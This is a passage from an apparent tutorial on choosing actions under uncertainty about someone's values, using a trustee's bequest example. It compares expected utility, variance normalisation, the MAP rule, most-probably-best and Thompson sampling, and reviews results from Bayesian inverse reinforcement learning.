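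The trustee has one advantage over the moral philosopher, because all four hypotheses describe the same woman. If her comfort in old age mattered equally to her under every hypothesis, the trustee could ask how much of it she would have given up for the reserve under h3 and for the museum under h1. These amounts of comfort would give the hypotheses a common unit, but only if the assumption about comfort is true.

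### Giving each hypothesis an equal say

If value can't be compared across the hypotheses, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting, also called variance normalisation. It rescales the utilities under each hypothesis to have the same variance, then averages them, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis.

1. Find the mean utility of the options under each hypothesis. Under h1 it is (10 + 1 + 7 + 5) / 4 = 5.75.
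2. Find the variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean. Under h1 it is about 10.69. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 3.27.
3. Subtract the mean from each utility and divide by the standard deviation. The museum's score under h1 is (10 − 5.75) / 3.27, or about 1.30.
4. Average each option's scores over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Mean | Standard deviation | A | B | C | D |
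|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.4 | 5.75 | 3.27 | 1.30 | −1.45 | 0.38 | −0.23 |
| h2 | 0.3 | 5.75 | 3.77 | −1.53 | 1.13 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| h3 | 0.2 | 5.00 | 3.24 | −0.31 | 1.54 | −1.23 | 0.00 |
| h4 | 0.1 | 3.75 | 4.15 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 1.51 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average | | | | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.24 | −0.12 |

Medical research scores highest, at about 0.24. The scores no longer depend on the original units. If the trustee multiplies the h3 utilities by ten, their mean and standard deviation also grow tenfold, so every score in the h3 row stays the same.

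There are two arguments for equalising the variance rather than some other quantity. MacAskill and colleagues appeal to a principle of equal say, which requires incomparable theories with the same credence to have the same influence on the decision. A theory under which all options are equally good has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by the distance between its list of utilities and the nearest list whose entries are all equal. For a given number of options, that distance is proportional to the standard deviation. The second argument is based on voting power. If we know nothing about how credence will be divided, a small increase in any theory's credence should improve the expected decision by the same amount, as measured by that theory. Variance normalisation is the only method that meets this condition.

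The philosopher Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed equalising the range, so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1 under every theory. In the bequest this also selects medical research, which scores 0.61 against 0.50 for the reserve. MacAskill and colleagues object that it gives too much weight to theories that divide options only into permitted and forbidden. They imagine someone who is 99 per cent sure of a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent sure that lying is absolutely wrong. Equalising the ranges makes a lie as bad under the second theory as that outcome is under the first, so she must not lie even to save her family from a murderer. Equalising the variances gives the absolute prohibition less weight, because a theory that puts nearly all options at one extreme or the other has a large variance for its range.

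The drawback of normalisation is that the result depends on the list of options. Suppose someone proposes a fifth use for the money, a motor-racing circuit, with a utility of 5 under h3 and −10 under the other three hypotheses. Nobody would choose it, but it widens the spread of utilities under h1, h2 and h4, and normalisation compresses the utilities under those hypotheses to compensate. The reserve now scores 0.55 and medical research 0.34, so adding the circuit has changed which option gets the money. If the hypotheses really shared a common scale, adding the circuit would make no difference.

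Splitting one option into two near-identical ones can also change the variance. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving the options weights that add up to one, so that the two halves of a split option share its original weight. Gustafsson replies that adding a duplicate can still change the result, and he agrees with the economist Marcus Pivato that the weights are an ad hoc repair. Normalising over every conceivable option would keep the scale fixed from one decision to the next, but nobody could carry out the calculation. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalise over only the available options and accept that the choice may change when the list of options does.

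They also intend the method only for theories that are incomparable. A trustee with good evidence that the client would have cared far more under h3 than under h1 should use that evidence, which variance normalisation would discard.

### When extreme stakes decide the case

Even when the readings truly share a scale, an improbable one can decide the choice if it assigns one option a large enough value. Suppose a stray remark leads the trustee to give a fifth reading a probability of 0.1 per cent, and under that reading the museum is worth 10,000 and the other options nothing. This raises the museum's expected utility by 10, to about 14.8, while medical research stays at about 6.4. The museum would still have the higher expected utility if the trustee cut the fifth reading's probability to 0.02 per cent.

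Philosophers call this fanaticism or swamping. Makins points out that it comes from the rule's sensitivity to high stakes, which is also what makes the rule attractive. A driver wears a seatbelt because a crash would be very bad, even though it is unlikely, and a rule that responds to high stakes in that case will respond to them in every case.

Infinite stakes are worse, because they leave the expectation undefined. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has a little credence in a theory under which lying is infinitely wrong, so the expected value of the lie is minus infinity. But he should also have a little credence in a theory under which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some of being infinitely wrong, so the rule cannot rank them.

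Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, considered either accepting the fanatical conclusion or giving such theories no more than an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. Accepting the conclusion doesn't help when the expectations are undefined. No evidence could ever change a credence of zero, which is too confident for a view that serious philosophers have held.

Their main reply is that ordinary uncertainty about facts causes the same problem. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That hypothesis would have dominated any calculation of expected utility, but nobody would have responded by deciding that the end of the world was less bad than it seemed. They therefore expect the solution to come from decision theory in general. They admit that decision theory has no wholly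 satisfactory solution, and that the standard proposal, which sets upper and lower bounds on utility, gives odd advice near those bounds. Even if the problem is not specific to moral uncertainty, the trustee still has to decide about the museum.

They add two suggestions for moral theories. The first is that an absolute prohibition might only rank options. How much worse a lie is would then have no meaning, so there would be no infinite number to include in the calculation. The second is that Doug might be unsure how to match the theories. If he equates the wrongness of lying under both, instead of the value of saving a life, the stakes are larger under utilitarianism. He should then lie as long as his credence in this second match is at least 1/99 of his credence in the absolute prohibition.

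Variance normalisation removes the problem by imposing a common scale, on which the fifth reading would add less than 0.002 to the museum's score. Another response is to ignore very small probabilities.

### The price of avoiding comparisons

Doubts about common scales seem to be a reason to prefer a rule that needs none. Gustafsson once defended such a rule but now argues that all of them share a flaw, which appears when someone makes more than one choice that depends on a plan, or learns something before choosing.

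In his example, you have a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. You are about to read a new argument that will raise your credence in one of them to, say, 0.6, but you do not know which. If the argument favours T1, you will face choice a, and if it favours T2, you will face choice b.

| Choice | Credences by then | Option | Value under T1 | Value under T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | T1 0.6, T2 0.4 | risky | 5 | 1 |
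| a | T1 0.6, T2 0.4 | safe | 4 | 4 |
| b | T1 0.4, T2 0.6 | risky | 1 | 5 |
| b | T1 0.4, T2 0.6 | safe | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory, the MAP rule for moral theories, leads to the risky option in both cases, since that option is always best under the more probable theory. Before the news arrives, if T1 is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the new argument will favour T1, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Choosing the safe option in both cases gives 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same under T2. The safe plan therefore has the higher expected value whichever theory is true, and the proof doesn't require comparing a unit of T1 with a unit of T2.

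Gustafsson shows that the most-probably-best rule fails in the same way. So does the Borda rule, which scores an option by how many others it beats and how many beat it. Range and variance normalisation also fail when they use only the options at hand. With two options, they make the gap between the options the same size under both theories, so they always pick the option that the more probable theory prefers. At choice a they equate a gap of 1 under T1 with a gap of 3 under T2, and at choice b they do the reverse, so the exchange rate between the theories changes partway through the plan. Posterior sampling also fails. Someone who draws a theory afresh at the choice, using the updated credences, gets an expected 3.64 under each theory, which is less than 4.

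Any fixed exchange rate avoids the loss. Let one unit under T2 be worth k units under T1. The risky option has the higher expected value at choice a only if k is below 1/2, and at choice b only if k is above 2. No single k satisfies both conditions, so nobody who sticks to one rate will take the risky option both times.

Gustafsson also gives a longer version in which an independent chance event determines which choice you face, since it may seem contrived for the news to do so. The same rules again lead to a plan that is worse under both theories, by 5.3 to 6 if the news moves credence by 0.1. A defender of My Favourite Theory could instead choose a whole plan at the start and keep to it. This would rule out the bad plan, because neither theory favours the risky option at both choices. Gustafsson objects that it means ignoring later moral evidence, and that nothing makes the starting point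 special.

The trustee chooses only once and expects no new information, so the argument does not show that any rule fails in the bequest case. It matters for someone who acts repeatedly on a posterior that keeps changing. Gustafsson still thinks that exchange rates between moral theories are arbitrary, but he concludes that maximising expected value with a constant rate might be the best approach, unless rationality requires people to be certain of one moral theory.

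Côté (2023) is more pessimistic in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*. His impossibility results assume only what he calls "reasonable and extremely minimal" definitions of a moral theory. They imply that expected choiceworthiness is undefined and that every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. If he is right, replacing averages with another rule would not avoid such results.

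Anyone who wants to keep the average therefore has to restrict what counts as a hypothesis. The bequest example already does this. It has four hypotheses, each of which gives every option a finite utility in a stipulated unit, so the average always exists. A decision maker who admitted every possible moral theory could not be sure of that.

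## When does it make sense to act on the single most probable hypothesis?

A trustee who doubts that the four readings of the client's letters share a scale can avoid the problem by settling on one of them. The MAP rule settles on a hypothesis h* and then on an option a*:

h* = the h with the largest P(e | h) × P(h)

a* = the a with the largest u_h*(a)

In the bequest, h* is h1 and a* is the museum.

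The rule takes little computation, because the trustee only has to find the largest product P(e | h) × P(h) and can leave out the denominator of Bayes' rule. When there are a huge number of hypotheses, a search can climb towards a peak of the posterior without evaluating most of them. The choice is also repeatable, and it is easy to explain, because the trustee can tell the family that the letters fit a love of the museum better than any other single reading. The trustee also doesn't have to say how much a unit of utility under h1 is worth under h3. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, count ease of use and freedom from such comparisons as the main virtues of the same rule for moral theories.

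The rule is common in practice, sometimes under other names. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) proved that five earlier algorithms for inferring rewards, most of them designed without Bayesian reasoning, amount to finding a MAP estimate under some prior and some measure of fit. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses a MAP estimate, but notes that standard methods could approximate the full posterior.

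### When only the right answer pays

Choosing the most probable hypothesis (the MAP rule) minimises expected 0-1 loss on hypotheses, so it is optimal when all that matters is naming the right hypothesis. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed such a game in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. One of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, sees a colour after each press, then names the biased button and is scored only on that answer.

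Suppose the player presses one button twice and sees red both times. That result has a probability of 0.81 if the button is biased and 0.25 if it is not. If all four buttons were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives this button a probability of 0.52 and each of the others 0.16. Naming it will be right 52 per cent of the time, more often than any other answer. Guiomar and colleagues calculated that the best possible player, who always names the most probable button at the end, wins 67.8 per cent of games. Their human players won about 61 per cent.

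Most decisions made for other people allow a compromise like medical research, the strong second choice that the MAP rule passes over in the bequest. A player in the button game has no such option, because no button is nearly right whichever one is biased.

The MAP rule does little harm when one hypothesis has most of the probability. Suppose the trustee became more confident in h1 and the other three readings kept their relative probabilities. Once the probability of h1 passed about 0.61, the museum would have the highest expected utility, and the MAP rule would give the same answer as the expected-utility rule with less work. The threshold depends on the utilities: if medical research were worth 9 under h1 instead of 7, it would be about 0.82.

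### Splitting a hypothesis

The trustee rereads the letters and notices that h1 has two versions. The client may have loved the museum for its paintings or for its building. Both versions give the four options the same utilities as h1, and they split its probability of 0.4 into 0.21 and 0.19. The most probable hypothesis is now h2, at 0.3, so under the MAP rule the trustee gives the money to the reserve.

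The trustee has learned nothing new about the client's wishes for the money. If they then split h2 into two hypotheses with probability 0.15 each, acting on the most probable hypothesis would again favor the museum. The expected-utility rule's choice doesn't change, because the two versions of h1 together contribute what h1 contributed before.

Newberry and Ord describe a more extreme case, in which someone is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 10 per cent confident in ethical egoism, the view that people ought to serve only their own interests. She divides her confidence in utilitarianism equally among ten varieties, so egoism, at 10 per cent, is more probable than any single variety of utilitarianism, at 9 per cent each. The MAP rule could therefore require an act that she is 90 per cent sure is wrong, even when another act is available that she is 90 per cent sure is permissible.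 Newberry and Ord add that the rule can't be applied without a principle for counting theories, since any theory that seems most probable might turn out to be several theories under one name.

### Adding up probabilities by option

The most-probably-best rule solves this problem by adding up the probabilities of the hypotheses that favour each option. However finely the trustee divides h1, its versions together give the museum 0.4. The reserve gets 0.5 from h2 and h3, so the money goes to the reserve whether or not h1 is split.

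Newberry and Ord call the moral version of this rule My Favourite Option. It selects the option most likely to be permissible. They illustrate it with Kira, who is choosing dinner. Three of her theories are forms of utilitarianism that differ over whose welfare counts: only humans, all vertebrates, or all animals, including clams. A fourth forbids eating pork.

| Option | Human welfare (40%) | Vertebrate welfare (30%) | Animal welfare (10%) | No pork (20%) | Probability of being permissible |
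|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible | 30% |

Kira would choose the pork pie under the MAP rule and the linguine under My Favourite Option. If only human welfare matters, her choice affects little beyond how much she enjoys her meal. Under the other theories, a wrong choice means the slaughter of a creature that matters morally or the breach of an absolute prohibition. Newberry and Ord think that maximising expected choiceworthiness would plausibly favour the curry, although the example doesn't give the numbers needed to prove it.

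Choosing the option most likely to be best also ignores the stakes in the bequest example. The reserve would still be the most likely to be best even if it were worth −1,000 under both h1 and h4, which together have a probability of 0.5.

The most-probably-best rule doesn't depend on how the trustee divides the hypotheses, but its choice can change when they divide one option into several similar ones. Suppose the reserve could go on either of two similar sites, and h2 slightly favours the northern one while h3 slightly favours the southern one. The northern site then has a 0.3 probability of being best and the southern site 0.2, so the rule chooses the museum, at 0.4, even though the probability that one of the two reserve sites is best is 0.5.

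With three options, the rule can also go round in a circle. Suppose the reserve is no longer available and the trustee compares the other options two at a time:

- The museum is better than medical research under h1 and h3, with a total probability of 0.6.
- Medical research is better than the mixed fund under h1, h2 and h4, with a total of 0.8.
- The mixed fund is better than the museum under h2, h3 and h4, with a total of 0.6.

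Suppose each change of plan costs a fee worth 0.1 under every reading. A trustee who starts with the museum would pay to switch to the mixed fund, pay again to switch to medical research, and pay a third time to return to the museum. They would have paid three fees to get back to the original plan, which is worse under all four readings than never switching. Comparing all three options at once avoids this cycle but doesn't identify a single best option, because the museum and medical research tie at 0.4.

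### My Favourite Theory

Gustafsson and fellow philosopher Olle Torpman used such circles in 2014 to defend My Favourite Theory, the MAP rule for moral theories. They argued that it gives consistent choices over time without comparing value between theories. Its main rivals either expose people to losses like the trustee's three fees or need a non-arbitrary way to compare theories.

The circle shows why. A trustee who follows h1 throughout ranks the museum above medical research and medical research above the mixed fund, so a trustee who starts with the museum and keeps to that ranking will never pay to leave it. But the ranking stays the same only while h1 remains the most probable hypothesis. Gustafsson's later argument concerns choices made after credences have shifted, and it counts against My Favourite Theory as well.

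The defence also needs an answer to the splitting problem. Gustafsson and Torpman treat two theories as versions of one theory if and only if you are certain that you will never face a choice in which they imply different actions. The trustee has only one decision to make, and both versions of h1 imply the same action. They therefore count as one hypothesis with a probability of 0.4, and the museum keeps the money.

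Requiring certainty gives remote possibilities about other decisions too much influence. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the museum will later ask the trustee whether to spend the gift on paintings or on roof repairs. The two versions of h1 would give different advice on that question, so they now count as separate hypotheses, and today's money goes to the reserve. If the trustee then learned that the museum would never ask, the money would go to the museum instead. Similarly, in the case of the ten utilitarians, one conceivable dilemma on which they all disagree would be enough to make us act on egoism. Newberry and Ord also find the proposal unsatisfactory.

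A looser test that grouped theories that usually agree would avoid these results, but it would need a threshold for how much agreement is enough. For a one-off decision, the trustee could instead group hypotheses that favour the same option. This would put h2 and h3 together and turn the MAP rule into the most-probably-best rule.

### The peak of a continuous posterior

When hypotheses lie on a continuous scale, the MAP rule picks the one with the highest probability density. Which one that is depends on how the inquirer parameterizes the quantity.

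Suppose w measures how much the client cared about wildlife, from 0 for not at all to 1 for more than anything else. The posterior for w is a Beta(2,3) distribution, whose density is proportional to w(1 − w)² and peaks at w = 1/3. Another analyst uses the log-odds, log(w / (1 − w)), as statisticians often do for quantities between 0 and 1. A small step in log-odds corresponds to a step in w that is w(1 − w) times as large, so the density over log-odds is proportional to w²(1 − w)³, which peaks at w = 0.4.

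Both analysts have the same evidence and assign the same probability to every range of w. But if the reserve is worth 10w and the museum 3.7, the first analyst values the reserve at 3.3 and funds the museum, while the second values it at 4.0 and funds the reserve. Under the expected-utility rule, both fund the reserve, because its average utility is 4.0 on either scale. The median of w is also the same on either scale, at about 0.39. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that the median is invariant under any transformation of a single quantity that preserves or reverses its order.

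Switching to log-odds is the continuous counterpart of splitting. It spreads out the values near 0 and 1 and bunches the others together, which changes the density at each point without changing anyone's beliefs.

The usual justification for the MAP rule is also weaker on a continuous scale. There, 0-1 loss has to count a guess as correct when it falls within a small margin of the true value, and statisticians often assume that the best guess approaches the MAP estimate as the margin shrinks to zero. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (Bassett and Deride, 2016) shows that this can fail even for a continuous density with a single highest point.

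Bassett and Deride's example has a sharp spike of height 1 at zero and a series of nearly flat blocks at 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each block is higher and narrower than the one before, but none reaches the height of the spike. With a margin of 1/128 on either side, a guess at zero has a 0.0143 probability of being right, because the spike falls away so quickly. A guess in the middle of the sixth block has a 0.0154 probability. As the margin shrinks, the best guess moves further from the MAP estimate at zero. Bassett and Deride also give a condition on the shape of the density under which the usual claim is true.

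### Choi and Kim's case against the mean

The rewards in inverse reinforcement learning are usually continuous, so these objections apply there. Choi and Kim nevertheless argue that the MAP reward function is a better choice than the posterior mean. The mean averages over every possible reward function, including infinitely many that would make the observed behaviour a mistake, so it can produce a policy that contradicts that behaviour.

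The example has five positions in a row, s1 to s5. One action, called "advance" here, moves the agent one place right with probability 0.6 and one place left with probability 0.4. The other, "return", always takes it to s1. The true reward is 0.1 at s1, 1 at s5 and 0 in between, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The best policy is to advance from every position, and the observer sees the demonstrator do so. The observer already knows the three middle rewards and has to infer the rewards at s1 and s5, each between 0 and 1.

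Choi and Kim gave the observer normal priors centred on the true rewards. The best policy for the posterior mean reward was to return at s1, which the demonstrator did not do. With a uniform prior, the best policy for the mean was to return at s2 as well. The most probable (MAP) reward reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly under both priors.

The normal priors favoured the MAP estimate. They peaked at the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, so the MAP estimate started from the right answer. But their variance of 1 made them nearly flat over the allowed range from 0 to 1, so the mean started from two almost equal rewards, about 0.47 and 0.54. If a move off either end leaves the agent where it is, advancing from s1 is best only when the reward at s5 is at least about 3.9 times the reward at s1.

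The true rewards easily meet that condition, yet the mean still contradicted the demonstrations. If two reward functions both make a policy optimal, so does their average, so the mean can contradict the demonstrations only if the posterior leaves substantial probability on reward functions that contradict them too. The Boltzmann likelihood leaves that probability because it allows for mistakes by the demonstrator. An observer who thinks that advancing from s1 may have been a mistake has some reason not to copy it. Here the demonstrator made no mistakes, so allowing for them did harm.

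This also explains why the example doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that planning for the mean reward minimises the expected policy loss. The theorem is about the average loss over all the reward functions the observer still considers possible. Choi and Kim scored the policies under only the true reward function, so a policy can do very well on one of these measures but poorly on the other.

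Bajgar and colleagues scored policies both under the true reward and averaged over the posterior in 100 random gridworlds, which are small maps of squares with different rewards. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. Under the true reward, the policy based on the posterior mean scored 75.4. Averaged over the posterior, it scored 112.1, while the best policy for the true reward scored only 64.0. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the best policy for the true reward was not chosen to avoid squares the observer knew little about. An observer who didn't know the true reward therefore had good reason to prefer the mean-based policy. Bajgar and colleagues did not test a MAP policy.

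### The gridworld and racing results

Choi and Kim also ran larger tests on grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 squares. They divided each grid into regions, drew a weight for each region from a Gaussian distribution, and made moves fail 30 per cent of the time. Each set of demonstrations had 10 runs of 50 steps, and the results are averages over 10 sets. The table shows how much value, measured under the true weights, is lost by following the MAP reward or the mean reward. Both use the same likelihood. The Gaussian prior is the distribution from which the weights were drawn.

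| Grid | Regions | MAP, Gaussian prior | Mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, uniform prior | Mean, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | 0.16 | 2.21 | 0.13 | 1.38 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.63 | 0.35 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.34 | 2.24 |

With the Gaussian prior, the MAP reward lost less value in all four cases, though three of the gaps are small. With the uniform prior, it lost less value in three cases and much more in the fourth, and the MAP weights were further from the true weights in all four. Choi and Kim's figures for the uniform prior therefore don't support their description of the MAP method as consistently better in both value and closeness to the true weights.

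The Gaussian results are harder to reconcile with the theorem than the five-position chain is, because the weights were drawn from the prior. If the posterior were correct and the researchers had calculated its mean accurately, the mean would do at least as well as the most probable hypothesis on average over many random problems.

The experiment departed from these conditions in several ways. The demonstrator acted optimally, while the likelihood allowed for errors, and there were only ten sets of demonstrations. The researchers estimated the mean from random samples, each of which required solving a new planning problem. The sampling method took much longer to settle than the MAP search, and the published results include no figure for the mean on grids where every square had its own weight. The mean's loss was 2.21 with 36 regions and 0.54 with 144. Averaging alone gives no obvious reason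 for the easier problem to go so much worse, so the higher loss may also reflect a poor estimate or chance, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The MAP search could stop at a local peak instead of the highest one, but Choi and Kim found that it worked well in practice. That is a reason to use it as a method of calculation when time is short, whether or not one accepts the MAP rule in principle.

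They also tested both methods on a simulated car race with a slow driver and a fast one. Both recovered the slow driver's policy. The fast driver reached the goal in about 20 steps, the MAP policy in about 25 and the mean policy in about 33. The mean gave too much weight to driving fast compared with finishing, so the car spent more time speeding round the track. Again, the prior for the weight on reaching the goal peaked at its true value.

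### Newer comparisons

These results date from 2011, and later work doesn't show a general advantage for the MAP reward. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) compared the mean and MAP rewards on five Atari games. For each game, they inferred a posterior over reward functions from 12 ranked demonstrations, without access to the score. They then trained one player on each reward and averaged its true score over 30 plays.

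| Game | Mean reward | MAP reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 |
| Breakout | 390.7 | 393.1 |
| Enduro | 487.7 | 135.0 |
| Seaquest | 734.7 | 606.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,118.8 | 961.3 |

The MAP reward led to higher scores in the first two games, but the difference was much smaller than the variation in scores from one game to the next. The mean reward led to higher scores in the other three, including one more than three times as high in Enduro. Five games are too few for a general conclusion, but this comparison is cleaner than the gridworld one because both rewards came from the same large set of posterior samples.

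Brown and colleagues also checked how risky the MAP player for Breakout looked under the whole posterior. Its average predicted return was 98.2, but the posterior gave a 5 per cent chance of a return below −370.2. The player scored about 400, while the best demonstration had scored 32, so it was doing things no demonstration had shown, and there wasn't yet enough evidence to judge whether they were good. The researchers then ranked one of its games above the demonstrations, and ranked the demonstrations above a game by a player that never released the ball. With these rankings added, the posterior gave a 5 per cent chance that the MAP player's return would fall below 289.1. The MAP reward alone could not have revealed the earlier risk or shown that the extra rankings had removed it.

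Researchers have not agreed on one practice since then. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) settled for a MAP estimate, while *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) cites Ramachandran and Amir's theorem in support of the mean. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) balances expected performance against risk across the whole posterior instead of using either estimate alone. It reports that, when demonstrations are ambiguous, this hedging outperforms leading imitation-learning methods that try to identify the demonstrator's one true reward function.

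## What is gained and lost by sampling a hypothesis and acting on it?

A decision maker can act on one hypothesis at a time without always favouring the most probable one. In posterior sampling, chance picks the hypothesis:

1. Work out the posterior probability of each hypothesis.
2. Draw one hypothesis at random, using those probabilities.
3. Choose the option that is best under the hypothesis drawn.
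4. If the result gives evidence about the hypotheses, update the posterior with Bayes' rule. Return to step 2 for the next choice.

Repeatedly sampling a hypothesis, acting on it and learning from the result is called Thompson sampling. It is named after W. R. Thompson, whose 1933 paper was about judging from two samples which of two unknown probabilities is larger. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, credit him with the method and also call it probability matching, because it selects each action with the posterior probability that the action is best.

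In the bequest, where a draw favours the museum, the reserve or medical research with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected utility is

0.4 × 4.8 + 0.5 × 5.4 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 5.26

This is 1.14 less than medical research offers and even slightly less than the reserve offers. No lottery could have beaten the best single option. The draw is also less likely than funding the reserve to pick the option the client would have liked best. It does so with probability 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.42, compared with 0.5 for the reserve.

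Sampling avoids several problems with the other rules. It needs no common scale. Splitting h1 into two versions, which changed the MAP rule's choice, leaves the museum's chance at 0.4. Offering the reserve on two similar sites, which lost it first place under the most-probably-best rule, leaves the two sites with a combined chance of 0.5. Moving 0.01 of probability from one reading to another changes each option's chance by at most 0.01. Extreme stakes get no extra weight, so the improbable fifth reading that dominated the average would raise the museum's chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

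### A single decision

*Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (Atanasov, Mallmann-Trenn and Seven, 2025) measured how much is lost by sampling when there is only one choice to make. Each test took between 2 and 10 restaurants from a large set of Google reviews and gave each rule between 1 and 10 reviews of each restaurant. A restaurant's true value was the average of all its reviews. The greedy rule picked the restaurant with the highest average among the reviews it was given. Thompson sampling started from a flat prior over the five star ratings, drew a possible set of ratings for each restaurant and picked the one with the highest drawn average. The table gives the average regret in stars for four combinations of restaurant and review numbers.

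| Restaurants | Reviews of each | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

The greedy rule had the lowest regret in all 90 combinations, with 1,500 simulations of each. Every restaurant had the same prior and the same number of reviews, so the one with the highest observed average also had the highest posterior mean, and the greedy rule was equivalent to the expected-utility rule applied to the same posterior. But the size of the gap depends partly on the prior. A flat prior implies an average of 3 stars, while the real average was 4.45, and a better prior might have helped the sampler.

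Atanasov and colleagues also show why exploration is wasteful here, using a related method that gives a bonus to products with fewer reviews. Suppose product 1 gets a rating of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and product 2 always gets a 2. The buyer sees one review of product 1 and two of product 2. Half the time all three reviews are 2s, and the bonus then leads the buyer to product 1, for an expected loss of at least 0.25. Breaking the tie with a coin toss would halve that loss. Trying the less familiar product could make sense if the buyer were going to choose again, but in this problem she chooses only once.

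### Learning by acting

Suppose instead that the client is alive and a carer arranges an outing for her every week. The carer knows from long experience that the client enjoys the museum with probability 0.6. The carer gives a probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis that the client loves nature. If the hypothesis is true, she would enjoy the reserve with probability 0.9, and if it is false, with probability 0.3.

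The reserve's expected enjoyment is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, so a carer who maximises expected utility one week at a time will always choose the museum. The carer learns nothing about the reserve from museum visits, so will never find out whether the client loves nature. If she does, she will enjoy every weekly outing 0.3 less than she could have.

With Thompson sampling, the first few weeks might go like this:

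| Week | Probability that she loves nature | Hypothesis drawn | Outing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | does not love nature | museum | no new evidence |
| 2 | 0.40 | loves nature | reserve | enjoys it |
| 3 | 0.67 | loves nature | reserve | enjoys it |
| 4 | 0.86 | does not love nature | museum | no new evidence |
| 5 | 0.86 | loves nature | reserve | does not enjoy it |
| 6 | 0.46 | loves nature | reserve | enjoys it |
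| 7 | 0.72 | | | |

Each good visit multiplies the odds that she loves nature by 3, and each bad one divides them by 7. The carer tries the reserve often while there is a real chance that it is better, and rarely samples the wrong hypothesis as the probability approaches 0 or 1. In the first week, expected enjoyment is 0.576, slightly below the museum's 0.6. By the third week, the sampling carer does better on average than one who always chooses the museum, and by the fourth, the sampling carer's average running total is also higher.

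A carer who maximised expected utility over the whole year would also try the reserve, because a visit now can improve many later choices. So in this example sampling has an advantage only over short-sighted maximisation. But a plan for the whole year is hard to compute. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, point out that the simplest problems of this kind have an exact and practical solution, but that general methods for planning under uncertainty scale badly. Thompson sampling only requires drawing a hypothesis from the posterior and finding the best action under it.

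Averaging can also prevent learning. *OMGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to predict the best action from everything that has happened so far. The paper shows that a squared-error penalty leads an ideally trained network to choose the posterior average of the best action, while cross-entropy, the usual penalty for predicted probabilities, leads it to sample from the posterior. It also constructs a pricing problem in which the averaging rule never learns enough to stop losing money, whatever the true demand. A network that outputs probabilities over a finite list of actions and draws from them explores automatically. In the paper's experiments the trained networks avoided the predicted failure, and Wang and colleagues suggest that small prediction errors caused them to explore by accident.

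### A standard regret guarantee

Statisticians call a repeated choice like the carer's a bandit problem, after the slot machine, and call each option an arm. Cumulative regret is how far the total reward falls short of what always choosing the best arm would have given. It is linear if the average loss per round stays above some fixed positive amount, and sublinear if that average falls towards zero.

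Thompson sampling has a standard guarantee for the beta-Bernoulli bandit, which has N arms that each succeed with a fixed but unknown probability. The prior treats the arms as independent and every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In each round the agent chooses an arm, sees whether it succeeds, and is rewarded if it does. Jeon and Van Roy note that under these conditions the expected regret after T rounds is at most a constant times √(N × T). Playing four times as many rounds doubles this bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per round.

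The carer's problem is a simpler bandit problem, because one arm's success probability is already known. In both problems, the agent gets the evidence it needs by acting.

### Longer plans and pairwise preferences

When actions change the situation, as in a Markov decision process, the agent can sample a complete model of those changes and of the rewards. In a version that Ian Osband and colleagues analysed in 2013, the agent finds the best policy for that model, follows it for a whole episode and only then updates the posterior and samples again. The expected regret after T steps is of order h × S × √(A × T × log(S × A × T)), where h is the length of an episode, S the number of situations and A the number of actions.

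That method assumes that the agent sees numerical rewards, which people often find hard to supply. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards with comparisons. In each round:

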